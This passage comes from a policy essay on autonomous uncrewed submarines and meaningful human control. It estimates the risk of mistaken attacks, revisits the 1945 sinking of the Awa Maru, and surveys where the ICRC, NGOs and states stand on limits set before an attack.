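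1 − 0.998⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

An officer who signed that estimate could hardly call the sinking of a merchant ship unforeseeable. Recording the risk would therefore make responsibility clearer than it often is after a crew's hurried decision, and would give the officer a strong reason to shrink the area or refuse the mission.

Every 12 hours, an officer must decide whether to renew the permission, and the decision is recorded with a name and a time. Fifty merchant ships cross the square in that period, so an officer who renews accepts about a 10% chance of a mistaken attack. If officers renew automatically, the chance over eight periods, or four days, is still 55%. Renewal reduces the danger only if someone checks the traffic and is willing to refuse permission.

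Responsibility is hardest to assign for the vehicle that learns at sea. Its commander could say that the software had changed since launch, and its engineers could say that the changes came from what it heard at sea. Testing would not settle who was responsible, because the software would have changed between its approval and the firing. The ICRC regards testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" as essential to meaningful human control. For this vehicle, those tests would have to cover the ways its software might change.

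### Crewed submarines also fire on poor information

Critics of delegation sometimes compare it with a well-informed human decision, but submarine crews often lack the information to make one. On 1 April 1945 the American submarine *Queenfish* detected a ship by radar in thick fog in the Taiwan Strait. The submarine's captain mistook the ship for a destroyer and fired. It was the *Awa Maru*, a Japanese liner to which the United States had promised safe passage, and more than 2,000 people died.

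A person made that decision on the spot and got it badly wrong. Advance limits might have produced a better result if they had forbidden firing at anything in the liner's path. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask users to consider whether an autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as the alternative. That is a fair standard, and a good classifier in empty waters might meet it.

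The case also shows two advantages of a crew. Headquarters had radioed its submarines to let the *Awa Maru* pass, so the crew could have acted on the warning, and a court-martial later convicted the captain of negligence. A UUV out of contact could not have received the warning, and investigators would have had to reconstruct its decision from software and orders that several people had written.

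Poor information is therefore a good reason not to demand certainty from uncrewed vehicles, but a weaker reason to remove the person who might receive better information in time. A navy relying on the comparison should also use realistic error rates for both crews and uncrewed vehicles, including attacks that a crew would have called off. Attacks that crews call off rarely leave a record, so the crew's contribution is easy to underestimate.

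### Who accepts advance limits

Stop Killer Robots insists on meaningful human control, so it would be unlikely to accept the fenced hunter. Human Rights Watch wants control at the time of attack. It told the 2025 consultation that the level of control should decide where states may use a weapon, "not the other way around", which counters the claim that open water justifies looser control. Austria similarly told the Review Conference's preparatory meeting that humans "must always remain in control", according to a United Nations transcript.

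The ICRC takes a position between the campaigners and the more permissive states, asking for control over a weapon's effects rather than the weapon itself. In the September 2026 debate, it shared New Zealand's concern that people must put a finding of lawfulness into effect as well as make it. By this standard, the fenced hunter might be lawful against destroyers in waters free of merchant ships, but it would be much harder to justify in the Taiwan Strait. The learner would probably fail because it is unpredictable.

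Several states accept limits set beforehand, though on different terms. Canada said people could take the necessary measures before or during an attack, depending on the context. Israel objected to wording that might require a human determination for "each specific use". Germany, Australia, France, Türkiye and Russia have also taken positions that allow for limits set beforehand. Most of these positions could allow the fenced hunter, but none of these governments has publicly approved a vehicle like it.

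Other states would accept indirect control only if it remains effective. Nigeria warned against "nominal or ineffective" human involvement, and Bangladesh did not want it to become "merely remote or procedural". Cameroon said human control should not be limited to the moment of launch. Mexico said in 2025 that control includes being able to intervene when the situation has changed. Norway suggested limiting the number of attacks a weapon may make before someone reauthorises it. A one-attack limit would suit the fenced hunter well, because a vehicle that had sunk the wrong ship could not attack another without reauthorisation.

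Chinese views are harder to classify. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Zhao and Su ask that a person approve each shot, and China's diplomats have promised more human control than either group asks for. If the 2022 paper still applies, the diplomats should reject the fenced hunter unless engineers give it a way to receive a stop order at any time. They could accept it without one under the looser wording their delegate requested in 2026.
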